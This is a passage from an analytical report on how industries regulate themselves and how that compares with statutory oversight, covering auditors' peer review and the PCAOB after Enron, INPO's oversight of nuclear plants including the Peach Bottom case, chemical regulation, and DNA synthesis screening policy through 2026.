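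In January 2026 the association backed a House proposal that would rewrite many of the main provisions of the Toxic Substances Control Act, though it has not asked Congress to repeal the Act. It said the changes would make reviews faster and more predictable, according to *ACC Backs House Bill Aimed at Reforming TSCA Reviews* (Chemical Processing, 2026). A slow review under the Act can keep a company from selling a new product, whereas the security programme had asked for fences and background checks, which companies could pay for while continuing to do business.

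Other companies have fought the EPA's rules in court. In September 2026 the Fifth Circuit threw out the agency's 2024 restrictions on the solvent methylene chloride and the finding of risk behind them. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell, in *Recent Federal Developments For October 2026* (2026), considers it the most influential ruling on the Act since the asbestos case. Congress put off amending the Act as the midterm elections approached. It extended the EPA's power to charge companies for reviews only until December 11, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

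## Auditors and the end of peer review after Enron

The chemical companies complained mainly about firms outside their association, but auditing had almost no outsiders. By 2002 about 1,300 accounting firms belonged to the profession's own regulatory programme, and according to GAO's *The Accounting Profession* (2002) they audited more than 99% of US companies registered with the SEC. The programme's weakness was its limited control over its largest members. Those firms did not ask for a law to fix this, and Congress eventually imposed one after two enormous frauds.

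A company that sells shares to the public must have an independent accounting firm check its accounts every year. The company pays the auditor, although investors rely on the work. In 2001 five firms dominated this business: Arthur Andersen, Deloitte & Touche, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). The Big Five also sold consulting, which by then brought in more money than auditing.

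### How firms reviewed one another

The peer review programme began as a way to avoid legislation. In 1977 Senator Lee Metcalf held hearings on whether the government should regulate accountants, after a huge railway bankruptcy and the discovery that companies had hidden bribes to foreign officials from their auditors. The profession's association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), responded with the leading firms' support by creating a section for firms with publicly traded clients. Members had to undergo peer review, and a five-member Public Oversight Board, funded by their dues, oversaw the system on the public's behalf.

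Every three years each firm hired another firm to review it. The reviewers examined its quality controls and a sample of its audits, then wrote a report for a public file. An "unmodified" report meant the firm had passed. Charles Bowsher, the board's last chairman and a former Andersen partner, told senators in March 2002 that the early reviews had led to real improvements at large and small firms. He also recalled that John Burton, a former chief accountant of the SEC, had warned in 1978 that people would come to see peer review as "mutual back scratching".

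Reviewers normally skipped any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit, so they missed many of the audits most likely to have gone wrong. A separate committee looked into those cases, but it did not meet the audit team and only occasionally read its working papers. The AICPA's ethics division could investigate individuals, but it usually waited two or three years for the litigation to end because it could not guarantee the confidentiality of its files. It could not demand documents or testimony, and its harshest penalty was to revoke someone's membership, while only state boards could revoke an accountant's licence.

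Large firms rarely did badly in peer reviews. In January 2000 the SEC announced that an investigation at PwC had found more than 8,000 violations of auditor independence rules, which among other things forbid auditors to own shares in their clients. PwC's peer review that year still ended in an unmodified report, with a letter of comments. The Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002) describes one expulsion, of a firm named after a single accountant that had failed to make the improvements it promised. Years later, Ernst & Young gave Deloitte a "pass with deficiency", which Going Concern describes as the first for a Big Four firm.

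### Who stopped the money in 2000

In December 1999 Lynn Turner, then the SEC's chief accountant, asked the oversight board to check whether firms were obeying the independence rules. The PwC findings came out four weeks later and made the request more urgent, because other large firms might have similar problems. The board planned special reviews of the eight largest firms.

On May 3, 2000, David Brumbeloe, director of the AICPA's section for auditors of public companies, told the board that the section would not pay any invoice that included charges for these reviews. He was passing on a decision by a planning subcommittee of the section's executive committee (Brumbeloe, 2000). The subcommittee also put off the board's request for a member firm to help revise the work plan.

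The letter said the section would withhold payment only until it agreed with the board that the reviews would happen and "all parties" accepted the work plan. Brumbeloe later said he had meant to suspend the work, not to threaten its funding. But in a September letter from the SEC (2000), Turner blamed "several firms and the AICPA" for cutting off the money, without naming the firms. Even on Brumbeloe's reading, the condition let the profession veto an investigation of its largest members.

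At least one of the Big Five wanted the reviews to continue. James Schiro, PwC's chief executive, publicly criticised the AICPA and urged other firms to pay their share, according to Consulting Magazine's *Auditor Independence* (2008). PwC had already been embarrassed by an investigation, and a review of its competitors might show that they were no better. PwC was in a similar position to the compliant firm in the two-firm example, which would rather see its competitor bound too.

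The other firms probably feared both embarrassment and the loss of consulting income. Journal of Accountancy reports that the letter came a week before a speech in which SEC chairman Arthur Levitt complained that firms judged auditors partly on how well they sold other services. The SEC proposed new independence rules in June. Evidence that violations were common at all the big firms would have strengthened its case for the rules and put that income at greater risk.

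That same month the Big Five and the SEC agreed on narrower reviews, which the oversight board would still conduct. The board asked the firms for documents in July 2001. By mid-January 2002 it had not received them, and six months of talks on a confidentiality agreement had failed.

The profession also limited the board's budget. In August 2000 an expert panel recommended that the board set its own budget and that the profession be required to pay it. The AICPA instead approved a charter that capped the budget at $5.2 million a year. The board told GAO that the ceiling was proposed by the AICPA and one or more of the Big Five. Turner said Levitt accepted it to get the firms to agree to a charter at all. The ceiling was more than 50% above the board's recurring costs and did not apply to the independence reviews, but the board would have needed the profession's permission to pay for any other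 large investigation.

### From Enron to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

In November 2001 the energy company Enron announced that it would correct its accounts back to 1997. Deloitte was then less than a week from presenting the results of its peer review of Andersen, Enron's auditor. It extended the review to a sample of audits from the Houston office that had handled Enron. It followed the profession's rules and left out the Enron audits themselves because of pending lawsuits, although those were the audits investors most needed someone to check. Enron went bankrupt in December, and Deloitte gave Andersen an unmodified report. The oversight board's staff spent about 700 hours monitoring the review and agreed with the result.

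On January 17, 2002, Harvey Pitt, Levitt's successor at the SEC, proposed a new private body to monitor and discipline auditors, with most of its members from outside the profession. Pitt had discussed the plan with the AICPA and the Big Five but not with the Public Oversight Board, which had asked to take part. Three days later the board voted unanimously to dissolve itself, comparing the decision to an auditor resigning when it can no longer properly check a client's accounts. It closed on May 1.

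Before closing, the board asked Congress to create an institute by statute, independent of the profession and with the power to demand testimony and documents. The institute would charge fees to public companies so that auditors could not cut off its money. Its own staff would replace peer reviewers at firms with more than 100 public clients. The request came from within the private system, but from overseers who had no audit business to protect. Bowsher told the senators that the AICPA and several of the Big Five were resisting major reform.

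The profession made one concession on February 1, when the AICPA said it would not oppose a federal law restricting two services that auditors sold to their audit clients, information technology design and internal audit work. It had reason to concede, since both Congress and the president were already considering limits on such services.

The scandals removed most of the profession's bargaining power. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and by the end of August the firm had stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Also in June 2002, the telephone company WorldCom, another Andersen client, revealed that it had misstated its accounts by nearly $4 billion. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July, by 423 to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate. An accounting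 firm that opposed the bill in those weeks would have looked as if it had something to hide, so its public statements would be poor evidence of what it wanted.

The choice of a chairman for the new regulator caused another dispute. PBS (2002) reported in October that Senator Paul Sarbanes wanted Pitt to resign for appearing to bow to "political and industry pressures" when he chose William Webster over John Biggs, a former member of the Public Oversight Board. The heads of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury, whom the law required the SEC to consult, praised the choice.

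The Big Five's behaviour does not support the idea that firms will seek public law when their private body cannot control them. They had accepted private rules in 1977 to avoid a law, and weakened the board when it tried to investigate them. In the two-firm example, they could expect a high k, because a public inspector would publish their mistakes, which could help people suing them, and a statute might stop them from selling consulting to their audit clients. They also had little to gain from a stricter system while investors trusted the existing one. Enron destroyed much of that trust, but even then the firms preferred a private body whose design they could negotiate with the SEC.

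### What replaced peer review

Sarbanes-Oxley replaced the self-regulation of public company auditors with oversight established by law. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that writes auditing standards for public companies, inspects their auditors and punishes violations. Public companies and brokers pay for it. The SEC appoints the board's members, can remove them at will, and must approve its rules and budget.

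The PCAOB's own staff carry out the inspections. Maurer (2025), in *Audit Watchdog Created After Enron Might Be Dismantled*, put the inspection division at nearly 500 people. Inspectors visit firms with at least 100 public clients every year and smaller firms at least once every three years, and the PCAOB publishes a report on each inspection. The most widely used measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. For the Big Four, the largest firms since Andersen's collapse, that share was 26% in both 2022 and 2023.

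Peer review survives for audits of private companies. Auditors rarely find fault with the biggest firms in these reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute. The results differ sharply from those for public-company audits, but the two systems measure different things. A peer review grades a firm's controls as a whole, so a firm can pass even if some of its audits were poor.

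The profession kept some influence over the new system. The PCAOB began by adopting the AICPA's auditing standards as a temporary measure, and in 2025 it still used more than 30 of them. It was also slow to punish senior people. The campaign group POGO calculated in *How an Agency You've Never Heard Of* that the PCAOB had by then fined individuals at the US Big Four a total of $410,000, less than a single partner can earn in a year. Enforcement later became much tougher under Erica Williams, who chaired the PCAOB until 2025 and secured record fines.

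Researchers have studied peer review and PCAOB inspections extensively without reaching firm conclusions about how much either improves audits. Nemit Shroff, an accounting professor at MIT, told Maurer that the PCAOB had played a major role in preventing large accounting failures since Enron and WorldCom. Shroff knows the subject well but also sits on a PCAOB advisory group. The effects of inspections are hard to separate from those of the rest of Sarbanes-Oxley, which also made chief executives certify their companies' accounts.

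### The attempt to abolish the regulator

In April 2025 the House Financial Services Committee voted 30 to 22, along party lines, to abolish the PCAOB and move its duties to the SEC, according to CFO Brew's *House Republicans advance measure to eliminate PCAOB* (2025). Supporters said the change would save money and avoid duplication. Williams objected that the SEC would need years to rebuild the inspection staff and renegotiate access to auditors in dozens of other countries. The full House passed the measure as part of a large tax bill, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in a budget law. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shadow SEC Statement No. 5* (2025), by a group of law professors, welcomed the ruling and argued that abolition would have left the auditors of public companies with no oversight.

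The SEC then used its existing powers to remake the PCAOB. It replaced all but one of the members and chose Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent 40 years at Ernst & Young, as chairman. The PCAOB's budget fell from nearly $400 million in 2025 to $362 million in 2026. In November 2026 the PCAOB approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which the SEC still had to review (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

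The new leaders dropped nearly all the rules their predecessors had been writing and proposed to cancel a requirement that the largest auditors hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls. Logothetis wants inspectors to make more use of firms' own assessments when deciding which audits to examine. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that he told an advisory group this could let the PCAOB inspect more audits. The change would also make inspectors more dependent on information from the firms they inspect.

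In August 2026 the PCAOB reported that the share of the Big Four's inspected audits with serious deficiencies had fallen from 20% in the 2024 inspections to 8% in the 2025 inspections. Ernst & Young's rate dropped from 28% to 5%. George Kramer, who worked in the PCAOB's legal office for 12 years, questions these figures in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). If earlier trends had continued, the overall rate would have been between 14% and 17%. Kramer puts the odds that chance alone explains the improvement at 1 in 14,000.

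That calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it does not show whether audits improved, regulators became more lenient, or regulators changed which audits they inspected. Kramer suspects that the PCAOB or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings after firms challenged them. One clue is that the four reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas all four had the same date the year before. He admits this is speculation. The law keeps draft reports and firms' challenges confidential, so investors cannot check. A company's audit committee could ask its auditor what changed between the draft and the final report.

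### Did the firms come to value it?

The largest firms took no official position on the 2025 proposal to abolish the PCAOB, though they told Maurer that strong oversight was necessary. Former PCAOB members, academics and investors led the defence. The AICPA (2025) praised "healthy oversight" and offered to help policymakers. Its chief executive, Mark Koziel, said the arrangement would work either way, and that the AICPA could write the standards for public company audits again if asked.

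The bill would have moved inspections to the SEC, so the firms' neutrality is not evidence that they wanted to return to peer review. Many of them had complained that the PCAOB's rules under Williams went too far, and they may have had no strong preference between two public regulators. They seem to accept public inspection as a normal part of the business, a large change from 2002, and their complaints concern how strict it should be. The law firm King & Spalding told auditors in July 2026 that there had never been a better time to challenge inspection findings.

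A lenient public regulator may suit the Big Four better than peer review did, because investors are more likely to believe a good report from a regulator than one from a competitor. The chemical companies had a similar reason to like security rules that never became stricter. This leniency may not last, because Democrats will control Congress in 2027. *US SEC enforcement activity plunges two years into Trump administration* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, who is likely to lead the Senate Banking Committee, promises close scrutiny of the SEC.

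## Nuclear operators and a private regulator that was not replaced

American nuclear power companies also inspect one another, and unlike the auditors, they have kept their system. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the worst accident in the US industry's history, and every US utility with a nuclear plant still belongs to it. INPO has no legal authority over its members, but in 1988 it helped force out the leaders of a large utility. By then a federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had already shut down the utility's reactors.

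### One accident could close every plant

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The plant contained the damage, but the public reaction kept the industry from expanding for more than 30 years, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. The commission studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies.

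Before the accident, each nuclear utility behaved like an "island unto itself", as Rees puts it in *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth account of how the industry changed. Afterwards, utilities had to worry about badly run plants hundreds of miles away, because a second accident could turn voters and politicians against all of them. Rees credits this shared danger with helping to unite the industry. The threat was greater than the one chemical companies faced after Bhopal, because no reactor could run without a federal licence.

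A presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident called for strict public standards but also told the industry to set and police its own "standards of excellence". Two months later, the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They meant it to work alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and its standards exceed the legal minimum.

### How INPO puts pressure on its members

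About 20 people inspect each nuclear site every two years. Roughly a third are INPO's permanent inspectors, another third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest join for a single inspection and cannot come from the company under review. Accounting firms hired their own peer reviewers, but a utility must accept the team INPO sends. Each inspection takes five or six weeks, including two at the plant, and ranges from maintenance to how operators handle emergencies on a simulator.

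INPO can attract good inspectors because it matches industry pay. In 2010 it had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million, which utilities funded according to the number of reactors they owned.

After each inspection, INPO grades the site from 1 (best) to 5. At its annual conference, INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and reads out every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it to the others immediately. At the dinner for all the conference guests, INPO names only the plants that got a 1. A former head of nuclear operations at a large utility compared getting a 1 to winning an Academy Award.

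The grades also affect what utilities pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities it covers, insures them against plant damage and interruptions in output. The owners of well-run plants therefore help pay for accidents at badly run ones, and NEIL charges less for sites with good grades. NEIL also expects its customers to belong to INPO. A utility that left would have to show that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and the National Commission thought NEIL's board would quickly discuss cancelling its cover. A utility would therefore risk a great deal by leaving, and none has tried. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) proposes using compulsory insurance to encourage a mutual like NEIL for AI developers.

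INPO can also turn to the NRC, which can fine a utility or close its plant. The two organisations meet four times a year, and INPO notifies the NRC if it finds serious problems at a site.

### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

In the 1980s the Philadelphia Electric Company ignored INPO's warnings about its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for more than two years. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the dispute in a long letter to the company's board of directors in January 1988. The company's president, Austin, forwarded the letter to the NRC with many of the original documents (Austin 1988). The letter is INPO's account, but Austin accepted in the covering note that management had responded inadequately.

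In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found that the plant's performance was declining. They told the company's leaders that managers showed a "pervasive unwillingness" to confront poor work. INPO inspected again a year later, sooner than usual, and gave the plant a 5. The chief executive, James Everett, and his colleagues were so defensive at the meeting in January 1986 that Pate followed it with a special letter.

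That March, operators made mistakes with the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. INPO had warned the whole industry about such errors in December 1983 and later issued a fuller report. Peach Bottom's training coordinator put the report on the operators' reading list, but the operations engineer took it off. An INPO investigator concluded that the plant's courses covered the same material, so a lack of training was probably not the main cause.

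Pate went to Philadelphia in April to express his concern. The NRC was worried too. According to an NRC document, it fined the company $200,000 in June 1986 for a series of operators' errors. That November, the NRC's chairman met privately with Everett. By then the company had adopted two improvement plans and INPO had raised the plant's grade to 4, but the improvement was small. Inspectors made 23 findings related to problems from earlier inspections, compared with 25 in 1985 and 26 in 1984.

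On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. The company had hired six engineers from General Electric to help make the control room more professional. The operators resented them, and once laughed as they threw an inspector from the company's quality department out of the control room. The engineers told management about the operators' conduct and, when nothing changed, told the NRC.

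The National Commission says that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown. Pate's letter attributes it to the reports about sleeping operators, and his account is more believable because he had every reason to claim the credit but didn't. INPO's inspectors seem to have missed the sleeping, perhaps because operators tried to stay awake for visitors. Employees and contractors later alleged that everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time, and that operators had played video games and fought with rubber bands.

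The company asked INPO to form a panel of experienced executives to advise on its recovery, but sent the NRC a plan without properly consulting the panel. The plan put most of the blame on the plant and its operators, and required the operators to undergo psychological assessments. Pate told a committee of the company's directors in August that operators would surely ask why the managers did not need them too. He thought the plan might satisfy the NRC, but he did not expect its changes to last while the company's management of nuclear power stayed the same.

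Everett and Austin presented the plan to the NRC in September anyway. The chairman, Lando Zech, told them that the company's management problems were as serious as those at the plant and that he was not ready to let the plant restart. INPO inspected again that month and gave Peach Bottom another 5. When the INPO team met the company's leaders in October, Everett asked, in effect, why the team was telling him about all these problems when he had just reorganised.

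In his January letter, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that several people at the plant had lost their jobs but nobody at headquarters appeared to have faced consequences. He asked the company to send copies to NEIL, to the other utilities that co-owned Peach Bottom, and to the NRC's most senior officials. Austin sent the letter to the NRC on January 29, commenting that it raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned five days later, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019).

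Other executives also lost their jobs. According to an NRC transcript, Joseph Paquette became chairman and chief executive, and Corbin McNeill took charge of nuclear operations. The reactors were still shut in October 1988, when the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* blamed both plant and corporate managers for failing to identify and correct the operators' inattention.

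### What INPO could have done alone

INPO had used most of its private methods before the NRC closed Peach Bottom. It had sent extra inspection teams, written to the chief executive, met him in private and given the plant its lowest grade, a 5. NEIL, the insurer, had arranged in November 1984 to receive INPO's reports on the company, so it could follow the decline too. None of this produced the changes INPO wanted. The National Commission says that a 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after its first 5.

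When the NRC shut down Peach Bottom, the company could no longer sell the plant's power and needed permission to restart it. INPO's opinion then mattered much more, because a damning letter could prolong the shutdown. Before the shutdown, the NRC's fine and private meetings had achieved no more than INPO's letters.

INPO probably made it harder for the directors to keep the old management. They might have dismissed the NRC as an overzealous regulator, but Pate spoke for an organisation that other utilities ran, and the panel of executives from successful nuclear companies agreed with him.

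In other cases INPO achieved more by persuasion. Jim Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, testified in 2010 that during its first 15 years the organization had persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay starting them. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* does not name the companies. These companies would have known that the NRC could intervene if they refused, so their cases cannot show what INPO would have achieved without a public regulator.

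Without the NRC, INPO's strongest threat would have been to expel the company and hope that NEIL cancelled its insurance. That might have worked, because few lenders or co-owners would accept an uninsured reactor. But if the company had kept the plant running, INPO would have lost access to one of the most dangerous plants in the country. This risk helps explain why INPO preferred to keep bad operators as members.

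The utilities had little reason to ask Congress to make INPO's standards binding, since the NRC could already deal with a member that ignored them. But Energy Daily's *Industry slams NRC interference, Selin orders IG review* reports that INPO complained in the early 1990s, when Ivan Selin chaired the NRC, that the agency's staff were interfering in how companies managed their plants.

### Did plants become safer?

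US nuclear plants have improved greatly since INPO's early years. Ellis told the oil spill inquiry that a typical reactor produced about 63% of its maximum output in the 1980s and about 91% by 2010. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor to none, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell by a factor of six.

These are INPO's own figures, and they don't show how much of the improvement INPO caused. The NRC was regulating the same plants throughout, and operators were gaining experience. Researchers could compare chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care, but every nuclear utility joined INPO, so there is no obvious comparison group. A 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a model instead. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that, according to the study's model, INPO's work led to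 fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

Utilities also had a financial reason to improve. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, the rise from 63% to 91% means about 2.5 million more megawatt-hours a year, worth about $74 million at a hypothetical price of $30 each. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. In the two-firm example, keeping the safety standard cost each firm $4 million, but many of INPO's recommendations may have saved or earned utilities at least as much as they cost. INPO probably helped in part by spreading knowledge that utilities wanted. By 2010 some 13,000 people from the industry had taken part in its inspections and could take ideas back to their own employers.

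### The case against secrecy

INPO does not publish its inspection reports or grades, so people living near Peach Bottom could not know in early 1986 that the industry's inspectors had given the plant the worst possible grade. INPO's reports on the plant became public only because Pate's letter went to the NRC.

The campaign group Public Citizen compared some of INPO's secret reports with the NRC's public ones and found a range of problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor disclosed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), however, found no evidence that the NRC was then using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. The NRC's resident inspectors had to read INPO's reports and make sure that utilities had told the agency about every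 significant safety issue in them.

However, GAO found that secrecy was reducing what the public could learn. About 12 times in two years, the NRC had decided not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. One case concerned faulty settings on pressure relief valves at three plants. Unlike INPO's warnings, the NRC's notices were public, so GAO recommended that the NRC issue them anyway.

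The best defence of secrecy is that people are more open with inspectors whose reports will not end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Secrecy seems easier to justify for the inspectors' detailed notes than for the grades, which could warn the public without revealing who said what. But publishing the grades might lead utilities to pressure INPO to grade more generously.

### Why few industries could copy INPO

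The utilities that founded INPO were mostly regulated monopolies, so they could share safety methods without helping a competitor take their customers. Oil companies compete directly, so they have more reason to keep their technology secret. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* adds that joint action by oil executives raises antitrust concerns that are less of a problem for regulated utilities.

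When competition reached the electricity business in the 1990s, it weakened the peer pressure behind NERC's grid rules, but INPO survived. A company could profit by breaking the grid rules, whereas a careless nuclear operator was likely to lose money when its reactor shut down. Every other nuclear operator also still had to fear an accident.

Nuclear utilities also share liability. If the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's liability insurance, federal law makes the owners of other reactors contribute. Few companies in other industries have such a direct financial reason to care about a distant company's mistakes.

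The industry's small size helped. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports 26 utilities at 66 sites, far fewer companies and projects than in oil. All 26 chief executives could fit in a room, and inspectors from one plant could understand most of what they saw at another. The NRC also existed before INPO and already had the power to close a plant.

### Changes at the NRC since 2025

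In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to license reactors faster and carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. The agency's changes since then, including some to security inspections, cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC also expects to record fewer findings of very low safety significance. By 2028 it will stop leading the mock attacks that test plants' security and instead watch the companies run them, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

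The NRC is also losing experienced staff. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes Commissioner Bradley Crowell warning in May 2026 that interns and fellows would replace "the very senior, most experienced folks". The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time employees.

The NRC says its oversight will remain effective because plants perform much better than they did 25 years ago. It will keep two resident inspectors at each operating plant, and it can still order a shutdown. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, has justified reducing inspections partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. He told Camacho that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The NRC also relied on INPO in 1982, when it cut back one type of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work.

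INPO may well notice most of the problems the NRC's inspectors will now miss. But at Peach Bottom, it knew about the bad management for more than two years and could not get the company to fix it. If utilities come to think the NRC is unlikely to close a plant, they will have less reason to listen to INPO.

New companies could also weaken INPO by staying out of its programmes. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Most of the nine had never built a reactor and may see INPO as more red tape. Place said that INPO was working with or talking to most of the leading reactor developers, and Oklo, another company in the pilot, hoped to join in 2026. Aalo Atomics thought it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework and first wanted to know how the NRC would oversee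 very small reactors.

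## DNA synthesis companies and the screening of orders

Companies that make DNA to order share the nuclear operators' fear that one careless competitor could ruin the business for everyone. A customer, usually a researcher at a university or drug company, submits a genetic sequence online and receives the DNA by post. Most of this DNA goes into ordinary research and medicine, but a few sequences come from dangerous viruses or code for toxins. Many suppliers therefore check the order and the customer before making the DNA. If an order worries them, they find out who wants it and why, and they can refuse it or notify the authorities. US law restricts who may receive some of the most dangerous sequences, but it does not require companies to check their orders.

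Screening costs money and rarely catches anyone. *Double-Edged DNA*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Blue Heron Biotechnology, one of the first companies to screen, had followed up many flagged orders by 2010 and found no customer who meant harm. A company that didn't screen would have saved money and probably noticed no difference.

DNA suppliers took an early interest in regulation because they disliked a law Congress passed in 2004. It made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime punishable by at least 25 years in prison, and defined the virus so broadly that suppliers feared breaking the law by accident. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), seven companies formed a consortium in 2006, partly to lobby for better rules before anything bad happened. The consortium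 relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

### The standards war of 2009

In 2007 five German companies formed a separate trade association, the International Association Synthetic Biology. Its members drafted a code of conduct that required an expert to examine any order that software had flagged. Some reviews would take a biologist with a doctorate up to two hours. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, the longest reviews would add $200, or 2% of the average order's price of about $10,000. That percentage was likely to rise because DNA prices were falling quickly while experts' salaries were not.

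In mid-2009 the two largest suppliers, DNA2.0 of California and GeneArt of Germany, proposed a cheaper system that left the screening to software. Critics objected that the proposal was weaker than the screening many companies already did. The journal Nature called the dispute a "standards war", and the proposal's backers dropped it by September.

The German association finished its code that November at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts. US officials attended, as did AstraZeneca, one of the industry's biggest customers. AstraZeneca wanted suppliers to regulate themselves but avoided saying how strict they should be. Taking a position might have settled the dispute, because suppliers needed the big drug companies' business. Generay Biotech of Shanghai soon adopted the code, presumably to keep its Western customers.

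GeneArt and Blue Heron did not sign, although both told Lok, in *Gene-makers put forward security standards*, that their practices differed little from the code. They objected to leaving technical decisions to a group of experts who did not answer to the companies. On November 19 they joined DNA2.0 and two other firms in announcing the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. The five had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to IGSC's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*.

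The consortium's protocol also required human experts to review worrying orders, and it differed from the German code only in minor details. The small companies had more or less won the argument about experts, but the large ones kept control of the standard. Any company could help draft the German code, whereas the consortium's five companies had written their protocol in secret and gave only members a say in changing it. The German association could do nothing about this because the largest suppliers had never belonged to it.

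### Federal guidance that asked for less

On November 27 the US Department of Health and Human Services published draft guidance for the whole industry. It was voluntary, relied more on software and demanded less than either private standard. Someone who helped write the German code says the American firms had lobbied heavily for the guidance.

That is plausible, but the lobbying may not have been decisive. Officials had been working on the guidance since June 2007, two years before the dispute. The consortium's founders said they had consulted closely with the FBI and other agencies for more than three years, which shows they had access but doesn't show they asked for a weak rule. The German association had also requested federal guidance, and Bionity's *IASB Welcomes New Recommendations of the U.S. Government for Biosecurity* reports that the association welcomed the draft. Robert Mikulak,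 a State Department official at the Cambridge meeting, had told Lok that the German code was similar to the guidelines the government was about to release.

The government also had reasons not to ask for more. A federal advisory board had recommended mandatory screening in 2006, but officials worried that binding rules would slow research and put American suppliers at a disadvantage. ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it wanted a baseline that small and foreign suppliers could meet, and that scientists did not yet know enough to write stricter criteria. It also stresses that companies need human experts to follow up doubtful results from screening software.

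Scientists and companies discussed the draft at a workshop in Washington in January 2010. One participant warned that companies that favoured cheap screening would adopt the government's method and others would have to follow to stay competitive. The department broadened the guidance somewhat before issuing the final version in October. Many companies were relieved to have a common standard, but some complained that it was lower than the one the industry had already accepted.

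The workshop participant seems to have been only partly right. There is little sign that the leading companies got rid of their experts, and the consortium kept human review in its protocol. But many executives began to argue that further private standards were unnecessary because their companies already did more than the government wanted. Work on new standards essentially stopped, and the consortium did not update its protocol until November 2017, eight years after the first version.

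The industry did not find a way to make companies comply with its screening standards. The German association had planned to certify suppliers every year and was considering testing them with fake orders. It hoped that regulators would build on its code, according to Bionity's *IASB Finalizes Code of Conduct for Gene Synthesis*. The consortium's requirements were much weaker. A company had to demonstrate its screening to join, but EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) notes that the consortium, which by then had 23 members, did not require later retesting.

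### Rules attached to research money

The first serious attempt to make screening compulsory in a US state was a 2021 Maryland bill, which would have required suppliers to obtain a state certificate and fined those without one up to $1,000 a day. The Maryland Tech Council, a trade group, argued that screening should be regulated federally and that state laws would create a patchwork. The sponsors withdrew the bill. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) lists no bill on screening in Congress before 2023, so in practice the council's position meant having no law on screening.

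In 2024 the Biden administration announced that scientists with federal life sciences grants would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that followed a new screening framework. Suppliers could attest to their own compliance. That September, the consortium revised its own screening protocol to match the federal policy.

The requirement was due to take effect in April 2025. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January, and in May he told agencies to produce a replacement with stronger enforcement by August. They missed that deadline by 15 months. In the meantime, Epstein and his co-authors heard from academic researchers who were unsure which guidelines applied.

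The White House issued the new policy on November 5, 2026. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the security non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, federally funded researchers will have to buy from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders with tools that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test the suppliers as well as their tools. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

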